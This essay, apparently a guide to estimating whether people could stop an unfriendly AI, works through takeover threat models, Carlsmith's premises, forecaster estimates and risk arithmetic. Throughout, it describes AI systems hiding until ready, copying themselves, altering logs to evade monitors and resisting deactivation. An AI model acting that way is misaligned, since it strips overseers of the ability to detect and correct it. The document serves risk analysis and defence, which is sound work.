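An AI that tries to take over the world also has to succeed at something it has never done. In the "bullseye" argument, titotal compares AI development to an arrow flying towards two targets. One contains the AI systems that don't want to defeat humanity, and the other contains the systems that could. People are safe if the arrow hits the first target before the second. titotal thinks the second target is very small, and points out that the world already contains eight billion general intelligences that can't conquer it.

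The argument relies on the fact that all complex software and all people have flaws. Training removes the flaws that affect an AI's ordinary work, but nobody trains an AI to conquer the planet, so the flaws that affect that task would remain. Bobby Fischer was a world chess champion who believed absurd conspiracy theories, but those beliefs never made him lose a game. Similarly, an AI might be brilliant at research and disastrously wrong about how armies behave.

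If a takeover requires 20 steps and the AI succeeds at each 95% of the time, the plan works only 36% of the time. If the AI can recover from half of its failures, that rises to 60%. An estimator who accepts the argument still has to judge how often the AI could recover from a failure.

Critics reply that companies do train AI in much of what a takeover would need, because they want it to plan, persuade customers, write and break software, and run large organisations. Flaws in those skills would lose the companies money, so they have a strong reason to fix them. Critics add that if one AI's takeover attempt fails, people will build a more capable AI. Seven independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance that at least one succeeds.

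titotal's answer is that each failure would make the next attempt harder, because people would learn the AI's methods and spend more on safety. If every failure halved the next AI's chance, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the combined chance would never exceed 19%, however many AIs tried. The slow progress of legislation since the attack on Hugging Face makes halving look optimistic, and an AI would also have to leave people able to learn from its failure.

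### Defenders with AI of their own

All these arguments change if defenders have AI too. In *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy because the world is too unpredictable to plan far ahead. An AI's largest advantage would therefore be in short tasks with clear feedback. People could use other AI systems for those tasks, which would leave an unfriendly AI ahead only in long-term strategy, where extra intelligence helps least.

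In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reach a similar conclusion from the history of security. They expect people to stay in control by using familiar methods such as limited permissions, monitoring and circuit-breakers. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before an attacker finds them.

AI now handles much longer tasks than it did in 2022, which weakens the claim that it will be best at short ones. But most of the evidence comes from software tasks with checkable answers, and models still seem to lack judgement, so Barak and Edelman may still be right about strategy.

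A more serious objection is that tools may not be enough. *Option control* describes the hypothesis that a superintelligent AI agent could be stopped from gaining a decisive strategic advantage only by another such agent. If so, people would have to trust a defender as free to act as the attacker, which is the risk Vermeer sees in a hunter/killer AI.

Trusting a defending AI is especially hard to justify just after another AI has turned against people. Suppose R is 60% if the defending AI is trustworthy and zero if it joins the attacker. If nine in ten AI models are trustworthy, R is 54% before accounting for what the attack reveals. The attack is evidence that something is wrong with how companies train AI, and if it lowers the chance that the defender is trustworthy to 50%, R falls to 30%. This strengthens the case for defending with a different model, and for using narrow tools instead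 of an autonomous agent where tools are enough.

### How R might change as AI becomes more capable

These arguments suggest three ways in which R could fall from Level 1 to Level 4. The figures below are invented.

| Shape | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Sudden fall | Above 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Decline to a floor | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

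In the first row, the AI gains 400 Elo points with each level, with the responders' extra resources already counted. This suits someone who expects a long struggle in which neither side loses everything through one mistake and a cleverer AI wins more often.

The second row assumes that an AI must succeed at 20 steps in a row. Its success rate per step is 70% at Level 1, 90% at Level 2, 99% at Level 3 and 99.9% at Level 4. This is the long and fragile plan from the bullseye argument, but it supports optimism only while the AI is unreliable, because R falls sharply once the AI rarely makes mistakes. If an AI hides until it is ready, R would also fall suddenly when the AI becomes good enough at hiding. A sudden fall is also likely if a group of AI agents can grow only above a certain size.

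The last row adds a 30% chance that some measure works however capable the AI is. It suits people who trust the limits of physics and cryptography, or who think that extra capability stops helping in an important part of the contest, as it does in tic-tac-toe. By definition, neither control of the power supply nor the defenders' own AI can guarantee this minimum chance at Level 4. Someone who expects R to stay well above zero may therefore believe that no AI will ever reach Level 4, and would express that better by giving that level a low probability.

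All three rows give an R of about 0.9 at Level 2, but they range from 0.18 to 0.65 at Level 3. Success against Level 2 AIs therefore does little to show which row is right, and people could stop many of them without learning that R was about to fall sharply. Tracking how reliably AI completes individual steps can give an earlier warning. When the success rate per step rises from 70% to 80%, a 20-step plan still fails about 99% of the time. When it reaches 95%, the plan fails only 64% of the time, which lowers R to 0.64.

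## Find the response estimate inside published risk estimates

The three curves above are invented, but published estimates of AI risk contain real judgements about whether people could stop an AI. They seldom include R as a separate figure, so readers have to find it within the estimate. The most detailed estimates date from 2021 to 2023, well before the attack on Hugging Face, and their totals are now mainly of historical interest. They are still useful for seeing how much of a disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about the response.

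### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, conditional on the earlier premises being true. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

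Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, to judge the same premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 58% |
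| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith calls the response "correction". It can be as easy as a laboratory noticing that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shutting the AI down, or as hard as removing an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He thinks correction might well prevent a catastrophe but isn't guaranteed to.

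He has several reasons for optimism. An AI seeking power would still have to get computers, money and labour, and some of what it needs is hard to hide or replace, such as a chip factory that costs billions of dollars. The AI would also face better defences than those of 2021, perhaps including other AI systems. A frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors.

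On the other hand, AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from failures. A hostile AI might also behave well for years after its release, until some other crisis made it easier to seize power. If safe AI costs more or works less well than risky AI, people who defend themselves with safe AI will be at a disadvantage. Estimates of R can easily miss this disadvantage because it comes from the responders' own caution.

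### Work out R from the fourth and fifth premises

The fourth premise depends partly on the human response, because an AI can do $1 trillion of damage only if nobody stops it earlier. Carlsmith gives this premise a 35% chance of being false. He expects smaller incidents to come first, so the damage would reach this scale only if people hadn't responded to them adequately. He also thinks companies and governments would have strong incentives to avoid such losses, and that the AI's own abilities might be limited.

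In the fifth premise, the damage has already passed $1 trillion, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith puts the chance that people then permanently lose power to the AI systems at 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that people stop them.

That 60% isn't quite his R, because it leaves out every AI that people stop before it does $1 trillion of damage. Let r be the chance that an AI reaches that amount once it has begun to seek power. Then

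R = 1 − r × 0.4

Carlsmith doesn't give r, but his fourth premise limits it. If all misaligned systems would seek power, r is 65% and R is 0.74. If only 65% of them would, and nobody stopped one early, r is 100% and R is 0.60. So his figures allow any R between 0.60 and 0.74. The same calculation with the superforecasters' figures gives an R between 0.95 and 0.99.

The third premise also includes a little of the human response. Whether a system seeks power depends partly on its circumstances, and Carlsmith counts monitoring and physical constraints among these. If an AI behaves well only because it expects people to catch it misbehaving, the reduction in risk is counted under the third premise, even though it comes from people's ability to respond.

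These ranges cover every incident until 2070, so if there are several, R for each one would have to be higher. Carlsmith's APS systems could also be at Level 2, 3 or 4, because, as he points out, an AI can outperform the best individuals without outperforming the best organisations.

His standard of success is also lower than the one used here. He considers cases in which people can't remove a hostile AI, or won't accept the losses that removing it would involve, and end up sharing power with it. The fifth premise would be false in these cases because humanity would not be fully disempowered, but the response would still count as a failure here because people would not have regained the power to shut the AI down. An R taken from the fifth premise is therefore too high by the probability of such outcomes.

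Carlsmith considered all his figures unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10% but left the premises' probabilities unchanged. Reaching that total by changing only the fifth premise would require raising it from 40% to at least 78%, which would lower the implied R to between 0.22 and 0.49. Changing only the first premise, which covers when AI will arrive, would leave R the same, but even certainty about that premise would raise the total only to 7.9%. A new total alone therefore doesn't show whether someone has lost confidence in the response.

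### Reviewers who put the response in different places

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, collected reviews of his argument. The reviewers included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and some who stayed anonymous. Several explained what they expected people to do.

| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both | View of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
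| Anonymous | 10% | 90% | 9% | Early incidents would lead people to prevent large ones |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | Correction is fairly easy unless AI improves explosively or many systems deceive people together |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | Correction may work but isn't guaranteed |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | The balance between friendly and hostile AI matters, and people have advantages besides intelligence |
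| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | Too many organisations could each build a dangerous system |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | Society's response would probably be inadequate |

The first two rows show why an estimator has to look at both premises. The anonymous reviewer and Aschenbrenner have similar combined figures, even though the reviewer is far more pessimistic on the fifth premise, at 90% against 20%. The reviewer expects people to stop almost all hostile AI before it does $1 trillion of damage, while Aschenbrenner expects them to stop most of it afterwards.

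Aschenbrenner relied on computer security, control of computing power, help from friendly AI, and power being spread among many groups. Carlsmith's report contains a possible reply to the last of these. Many AI systems could compete with each other and still leave people out, just as chimpanzees have no say in a world that no single person or country rules. Rivalry between AI systems therefore raises R only if some of them help people.

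Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. METR found that an AI company could probably defeat a rogue deployment on its own machines, which fits Aschenbrenner's emphasis on control of computing power. But OpenAI's decision to let its test continue in June is the kind of inadequate response that Kokotajlo had in mind.

### Why the superforecasters' total was so low

Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares his estimates with those of superforecasters. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but less worried about each of the last three. The probabilities of the first three multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his.

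The fifth premise makes a large difference by itself. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with the superforecasters' 5% cuts his total from about 5% to about 0.6%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.006

Also replacing his estimate for the fourth premise with their 25% lowers it to about 0.25%. Putting his 40% into their calculation raises their product from 0.2% to 1.7%. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that misaligned AI would be easier to build than aligned AI, but they expected much less to follow from it. Someone who read only the totals might wrongly conclude that they expected AI to be safer by nature.

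Their sixth figure, 40%, affects the total but not R. Several of them doubted that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, but for R, disempowerment would count as a failure either way.

The group's product of 0.2% is also well below its stated total of 1%. Each figure is a median, the middle answer when ranked, and the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's own product. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first says 10% and 50%, the second 50% and 10%, and the third 1% and 1%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the first two people each have a product of 5%, so the median product is 5%.

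Forecasters can also give a total that doesn't match their own premises. In September 2022, when 21 superforecasters first answered separately, one gave probabilities for the premises that multiply to 0.4% but a total of 15%. The group's medians at that stage had the opposite mismatch, with premises that multiply to about 0.9% and a stated total of 0.3%. An estimator who takes the 5% for the response therefore shouldn't assume that it produced the 1%.

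The forecasters also disagreed widely in that first round. Their answers to the fifth premise ranged from zero to 70%, with a median of 13.5%. The fall to 5% came after they had discussed the questions and others had joined, so it may partly reflect the change in participants. Carlsmith said that the reviews he had read had not changed his views much, and that he didn't know how far to trust superforecasters on questions so many decades away.

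The superforecasters gave a higher figure, 6%, in answer to a separate question. "Assuming that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070", they estimated the chance that humanity would "either go extinct or have had its future potential drastically curtailed" because of "loss of control of AGI by 2200". This is consistent with the 1%, since the 6% assumes AGI by 2070 and covers 130 more years. The forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the chance that it arrives by then and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200 is 40% × 6%, or 2.4%. The 6% also contains no separate term for the response, so R can't be recovered from it.

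### Whether multiplying stages makes the risk look too small

Some critics think Carlsmith's method lowers his risk estimate regardless of the facts. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls this the multi-stage fallacy. People like to appear reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each premise a probability near 50%. At 50% each, six premises multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, even if both sets describe the same risk. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

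To avoid the fallacy, a forecaster has to ask how the truth of each premise would change the probability of the next. If AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, people probably respond badly, so the estimated chance of disempowerment should rise.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that there is an even chance that institutions are competent. If they are, the fourth premise has a probability of 40% and the fifth 10%. If they aren't, the figures are 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, as in Carlsmith's estimate, and multiply to 26%. But the true chance of both is

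0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.335

With Carlsmith's other premises unchanged, the total rises from 5.1% to 6.6%. An estimator should correct an error of this size, but it is far too small to explain why Soares puts the risk at 77%.

Soares reached that figure using the shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. That version has only three premises, so it is less prone to the fallacy.

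| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Misaligned but attractive systems are much easier to build than aligned ones | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | About 5% | 77% |

The third premise includes the human response, and it accounts for almost a fivefold difference between Soares's and Carlsmith's risk estimates, out of a total difference of about seventeenfold. Soares's estimate that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe 95% of the time limits R to at most 5%, while Carlsmith's figure allows an R of up to 80%.

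Besides doubting warning shots, Soares thinks few AI systems will be able to do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone. An AI might pass through that range within days, and people would then never face a dangerous AI they could beat. Carlsmith found this partly persuasive and considered raising the probability of his fifth premise. He also imagined an AI that killed 50 million people before the world stopped it by switching off the internet, and thought intense international cooperation would follow. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds but expected AI to skip that stage.

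This disagreement is largely about which level the AI will have reached when it acts. Suppose two people both accept the gradual curve in the last section, with an R of 0.91 at Level 2, 0.50 at Level 3 and 0.09 at Level 4. One puts the chances of meeting an AI at these levels at 70%, 20% and 10%, and gets an average R of 0.75. The other puts them at 5%, 15% and 80%, and gets 0.19. Arguing about the response wouldn't uncover their disagreement, because they agree on R at every level.

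Carlsmith's main reply to the charge of fallacy is that some arguments do have many parts. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark attacks requires three unlikely events, and anyone who estimates the probability in one step will probably overlook how low it is. He thinks an AI catastrophe also requires several things, namely that AI arrives, alignment is hard, and people fail, and that a reasonable person can be unsure about each separately. His three-premise version gives about the same total as the longer one, although he admits he was used to the longer one when he wrote the shorter one.

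Soares also proposes reversing the argument, so that survival requires several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% respectively would give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that people might not need all three to survive, since even a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem.

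Both have a point where R is concerned. Splitting a catastrophe into stages tends to lower the estimated risk, but splitting the response into stages lowers R and so raises it. Since responders can sometimes skip or retry a stage, an R calculated that way may be too low, just as Carlsmith's 5% may be. An estimator can guard against both errors by estimating R both directly and in stages, then explaining any large difference.

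Lifland, who put the total at 30%, objects that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one AI, or one group of them, defeating humanity. He would rather they ask how the world could reach a state in which no company or government would ever release such an AI. He compares this to a board game, in which players look for positions from which they can expect to win. Because many organisations may be able to build dangerous AI, he thinks very high probabilities of failure can be justified, even though they sound overconfident.

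Carlsmith agrees that the world needs to reach such a state, but thinks asking about good futures in general would bring in too many other dangers, such as people misusing AI that obeys them. Lifland's objection still matters for R, because a response may succeed completely yet leave the next developer free to make the same mistake.

### Thorstad's objection from the other side

Thorstad thinks the argument overstates the danger that exists before humans respond. When he reviewed the original report, he put the total risk at about 0.00002%, mainly because he gave the third premise a probability of only 0.1%. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), criticises *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

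Thorstad accepts that power would often be useful to an AI. But money is useful to him too, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, an AI would have to want power enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad argues that neither the known examples of misaligned AI nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking show that AI systems would want power that much.

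He also tested a language model on the well-known example of a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run experiments. The model refused to consider it and explained why it would be wrong. That is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so despite knowing that it was unethical. But nothing they did came close to an attempt to disempower humanity, so the incident doesn't refute Thorstad either.

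If Thorstad is right, U is much lower than Carlsmith thought. R might be higher too, because an AI with modest aims would have less reason to fight for its survival than one that wanted to rule the world. However, he argues only that the leading arguments fail to prove their conclusion, which justifies less confidence in a high U but not any particular low value.

He criticises Carlsmith's 2025 restatement of the argument, which still has six premises. The fifth is still that the problem grows into the full disempowerment of humanity, so the human response remains part of a premise about what AI will do, as it was in 2021.

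### Models that show the response separately

A *fault tree* makes the response easier to find. Engineers use these diagrams to work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. If several failures must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that none of them happens and subtracts it from one.

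In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. The tree includes measures that people could take to reduce the risk. Failed containment is one of the conditions for catastrophe, so the model represents R separately. Barrett and Baum intended the model as a foundation for later estimates and didn't give a value for R.

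An estimator could extend such a tree by asking how containment might fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody notices the AI in time, a 20% chance that nobody with authority acts, and a 15% chance that the measures don't work. Any of these is enough for the response to fail, so if they are independent, R is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

In this tree, reducing the chance that nobody acts would help most. Halving it would raise R to 0.69, while halving the chance that nobody notices would raise R only to 0.65.

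The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, drew a much larger map of the debate in 2021 and 2022. Part of the map covers whether people could correct course after building misaligned AI, and links the answer to how suddenly AI improves. This handles the correlations that worry Soares better than a simple list of premises does, because the map can lower both the chance of detecting the AI and the chance of containing it if AI improves suddenly. But someone has to estimate dozens of these connections, and a mistake among them is harder to notice than one in a list of six premises.

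### What the sceptics and the worried disagreed about

Neither method settles how good the response would be. In spring 2023, researchers had 11 people who were worried about AI discuss their differences with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

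The groups were far closer over a much longer period, with the worried group giving a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics 30%. Such outcomes included severe falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of the sceptics' optimism about this century may therefore come from expecting slow change, which would give people time to respond. Their optimism doesn't show that they expected people to defeat any AI, however capable.

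The groups also disagreed about how well an AI could avoid deactivation, which directly affects R. METR's findings partly support each side, because the models could plausibly start a rogue deployment but couldn't protect it from a determined search.

An earlier forecasting tournament by the same institute offers another way to look for a response term. Participants separately estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity and the risk of extinction.

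| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 18% | 25% |

The experts thought extinction was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' medians imply similar chances that a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate of those chances, and some of the catastrophes might involve people using AI as a weapon. The chance that a catastrophe stops short of extinction is also much higher than R, since people can survive an AI that they never manage to remove.

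Still, the result is very different from the comparison with Carlsmith, where the superforecasters' figure for the fifth premise was one-eighth of his. This may be partly because the questions start at different points. Once a catastrophe has killed 800 million people, there is little chance left for an early response, whereas people may still be able to stop an AI that has caused $1 trillion of damage. The same forecasters can therefore seem to agree or disagree about the response depending on how far the AI has got when the question starts.

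## Calculate the overall risk and test how far it depends on the response

Most published estimates bury the response inside a premise about what AI will do. An estimator who wants to see what the response contributes can instead give each capability level three probabilities:

- P, the probability that the most capable unfriendly AI to appear in a given period is at that level
- 1 − R, the probability that the response to it fails
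- C, the probability that the failure ends in catastrophe

Multiplying the three gives the level's contribution to the risk, and the total is the sum of the contributions:

risk = P₂(1 − R₂)C₂ + P₃(1 − R₃)C₃ + P₄(1 − R₄)C₄

The levels' contributions can be added because only one level can be the highest that appears. Level 1 is left out because its contribution would be close to zero.

The simpler formula U × (1 − R) had no C because it gave only the chance that people fail to stop an AI. Failure doesn't always lead to catastrophe. A Level 2 AI might survive for years and still do far less damage than people feared, as the Conficker worm did. C should cover only what the AI goes on to do, and any chance that people stop it later belongs in R.

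### A worked total

All the inputs in this example are invented except the values of R for Levels 2 and 3, which come from the race between response and AI. In that race, detection takes 10 days, and the AI needs 100 days to reach the point of no return at Level 2 and 10 days at Level 3.

| Level | P | R | C | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 6.5% |
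| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.5% |
| Total | 0.75 | | | 11.1% |

The remaining 25% is the chance that no unfriendly AI above Level 1 appears.

If responders cut detection time from 10 days to one at Levels 2 and 3, R rises to 0.95 and 0.64, and the total risk falls to 8.2%. More than half of the remaining risk comes from Level 4, where faster detection was assumed not to help. Even a perfect response at Levels 2 and 3 would leave a risk of 4.5%.

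With no response, the risk would be 15.8%. The response in the table removes only 29% of that risk, although people stop the AI in 68% of the cases where one appears. Most of these successes are at Level 2, where failure would rarely have been a catastrophe, so the overall success rate overstates how much the response reduces the risk.

For the same reason, an estimator has to multiply within each level before adding. Using the averages instead (a 75% chance of an unfriendly AI, an R of 0.68 and a C of 0.21) gives a total of 5.1%, less than half the correct figure.

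### Find the inputs that matter most

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time and recalculates the total. The ranges for R below come mostly from the three curves of how R might fall as AI improves. The other ranges are guesses.

| Input changed | From | To | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| R at Level 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 11.0% to 11.5% |
| R at Level 3 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 8.1% to 12.8% |
| R at Level 4 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
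| C at Level 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 7.2% to 15.0% |
| P at Level 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 6.3% to 17.6% |
| P at Level 4 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 7.5% to 24.7% |

In this example, how capable the AI will be matters more than how well people respond to it. This result depends partly on the ranges. Someone who thought R at Level 3 could be anywhere from zero to one would get totals from 4.6% to 14.6%.

Nuclear engineers use two standard measures to rank the parts of a power station by their importance to safety, and both also work for the human response to an unfriendly AI. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists them in its guidance on uncertainty. *Fussell-Vesely importance* is roughly the share of the total risk that would disappear if a part never failed. *Risk achievement worth* is how many times larger the risk would be if the part always failed.

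| Response at | Share of risk removed if it always worked | Risk multiplied by, if it never worked |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 1% | 1.08 |
| Level 3 | 58% | 1.31 |
| Level 4 | 40% | 1.02 |

The two measures differ at Level 4. We would gain a lot from a response that worked there, but lose almost nothing by neglecting the present one, because it hardly ever works. At Level 3, we would also gain a lot from a response that worked, but we would lose something by neglecting the present one.

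Anyone who estimates R from incidents has the best evidence for Level 2, where R matters least. R matters much more once there is more than one incident.

### Allow for repeated incidents

If each response succeeds with probability R and the incidents are independent, people stop all n incidents with probability Rⁿ. An R of 0.99 therefore gives only a 61% chance of stopping all 50 of 50 incidents. For a 90% chance, R would have to be about 0.998.

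The same arithmetic can work against an AI. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an AI under human control faces a fixed chance p of shutdown in each period, so it is still running after t periods with probability (1 − p)^t. If p is 1% a month, an AI that needs 50 months to prepare has a 61% chance of running that long.

One escape isn't necessarily a catastrophe, so the calculation must also include C. At Level 2 in the worked example, each incident ends in catastrophe with probability 0.13 × 0.02, or 0.26%. Over 50 incidents, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 12%. If a world with Level 2 AI has 50 such incidents instead of one, the contribution of Level 2 rises from 0.1% to 6.1%, and the total from 11% to 17%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a world that faces a Level 3 AI has probably had Level 2 incidents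 first.

If there are 50 incidents, faster detection cuts the total risk by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3 if there is only one. Nobody knows how many incidents to expect, but 50 seems a more natural assumption than one because many companies already run Level 2 systems. At Level 4 the number of incidents hardly matters, since people would be unlikely to survive the first with their power intact.

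### Work out which uncertainties are shared

These figures treat R as known. Suppose instead that an estimator thinks R is equally likely to be 0.999 or 0.9, depending on whether the monitoring that every company uses can detect a certain kind of deception. People have a 95% chance of stopping all 50 incidents if it can and a 0.5% chance if it can't, so their overall chance is the average, about 48%.

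Averaging R first gives a very different answer. The average R is 0.9495, and 0.9495⁵⁰ is about 7.5%. That would be correct if the monitoring worked or failed independently in each incident. Here it works either in all 50 incidents or in none, and the estimator doesn't know which, so they have to calculate the result for each possibility and then average the results.

Because the incidents share the same unknown R, people can also learn about it from past outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes expert probabilities as degrees of belief that new evidence can update. In the example, 20 successes in a row would raise the probability that R is 0.999 from 50% to 89%, and the chance of stopping all of the next 30 incidents would be 87%. But this works only if people know about every incident, because a record of 20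 successes would look the same if one more AI had gone unnoticed.

Every response has to succeed in this example, so treating the incidents as independent overstates the risk. When one success is enough, the same assumption understates it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards add no protection.

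Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many of them would fail under the same conditions. They covered training and design but not monitoring or emergency response, where it matters just as much whether safeguards would fail together. If a security team, its AI assistant and an outside auditor all look for intruders in the same logs, an AI that alters those logs can evade all three.

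Failures can be related even when the systems share no physical part. Suppose two companies use monitors of the same design on separate machines, and the design misses either 1% or 19% of attacks, with equal probability. Both monitors will miss the same kind of attack 1.8% of the time on average, because if one has the high miss rate, the other does too. Multiplying their average miss rates of 10% would give only 1%. Nuclear engineers call this dependence the *state-of-knowledge correlation*, and guidance from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, covers how to include it.

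### State a range

A single total of 11% doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. The usual way to show this is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. The estimator assigns probabilities to a range of values for each input, and a computer draws a value for each at random, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimator can then report the spread of the totals, for example by giving a range that contains 90% of them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose this for AI. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* rebuilds Carlsmith's argument with probability distributions in place of single figures.

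The simulation's accuracy depends on the ranges it starts from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to criminals and others who use AI for hacking. One expert reviewed each baseline model of an attack without AI, and a panel of experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario. The study also tried using language models to produce more estimates. The ranges would be even less certain for loss of control, where there is far less data on past attacks.

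The range for overall risk will be too narrow if the computer draws related inputs separately. If R at Level 3 is lower than expected, R at Level 4 probably is too, but separate draws let a high value for one cancel a low value for the other. The worked example has nine inputs, so 36 pairs could be related. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified".

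A small table can give much of the same information without a computer. Each row below uses one of the three curves for R, so R changes at all levels together. Each column uses a different view of how capable unfriendly AI will be. The probabilities for Levels 2, 3 and 4 are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.01 in the low view; 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 in the middle view; and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20 in the high view. C is unchanged.

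| How R changes with capability | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to a floor | 1.5% | 6.6% | 19% |
| Gradual decline | 2.2% | 9.4% | 27% |
| Sudden fall | 3.1% | 13% | 35% |

The risk roughly doubles from the top to the bottom of each column and rises about twelvefold across each row. If two people use these figures and their risk estimates differ by a factor of ten, they must disagree about something other than the response.

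Jackson and colleagues point out that models which give different estimates of a risk may still give the same ranking of the measures that would reduce it, and they count a shared ranking as a good sign. Here, a perfect response at Level 2 would help less than one at Level 3 or 4 in all nine cells. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every cell assumes a single incident, so comparing the cells can't test that assumption. With 50 incidents, the order would change in some of them.

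If the nine cells are equally likely, the mean risk is 13% and the median is 9.4%. The mean is the better estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 41%, for example, should put it at 21%. The median describes a typical case, and a person can believe both that the world is probably fairly safe and that the average risk is high. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the same gap among 1,321 AI researchers surveyed about existential risk from AI. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

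That study asked language models the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models were trained on much of the same text, so the narrower range is not evidence that their answers are more accurate. A couple of hundred models agreeing on about 10% is much weaker evidence for that figure than a couple of hundred independent opinions would be.

The range needs to be only as precise as the decision requires. The NRC asks for more justification when a calculated risk is close to a limit than when it is well below it. If a government would act on any risk above 1%, all nine cells exceed the threshold, and refining them would achieve little. If it would act only above 10%, four cells exceed the threshold and five do not, so better estimates could change the decision.

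### Errors that change the answer

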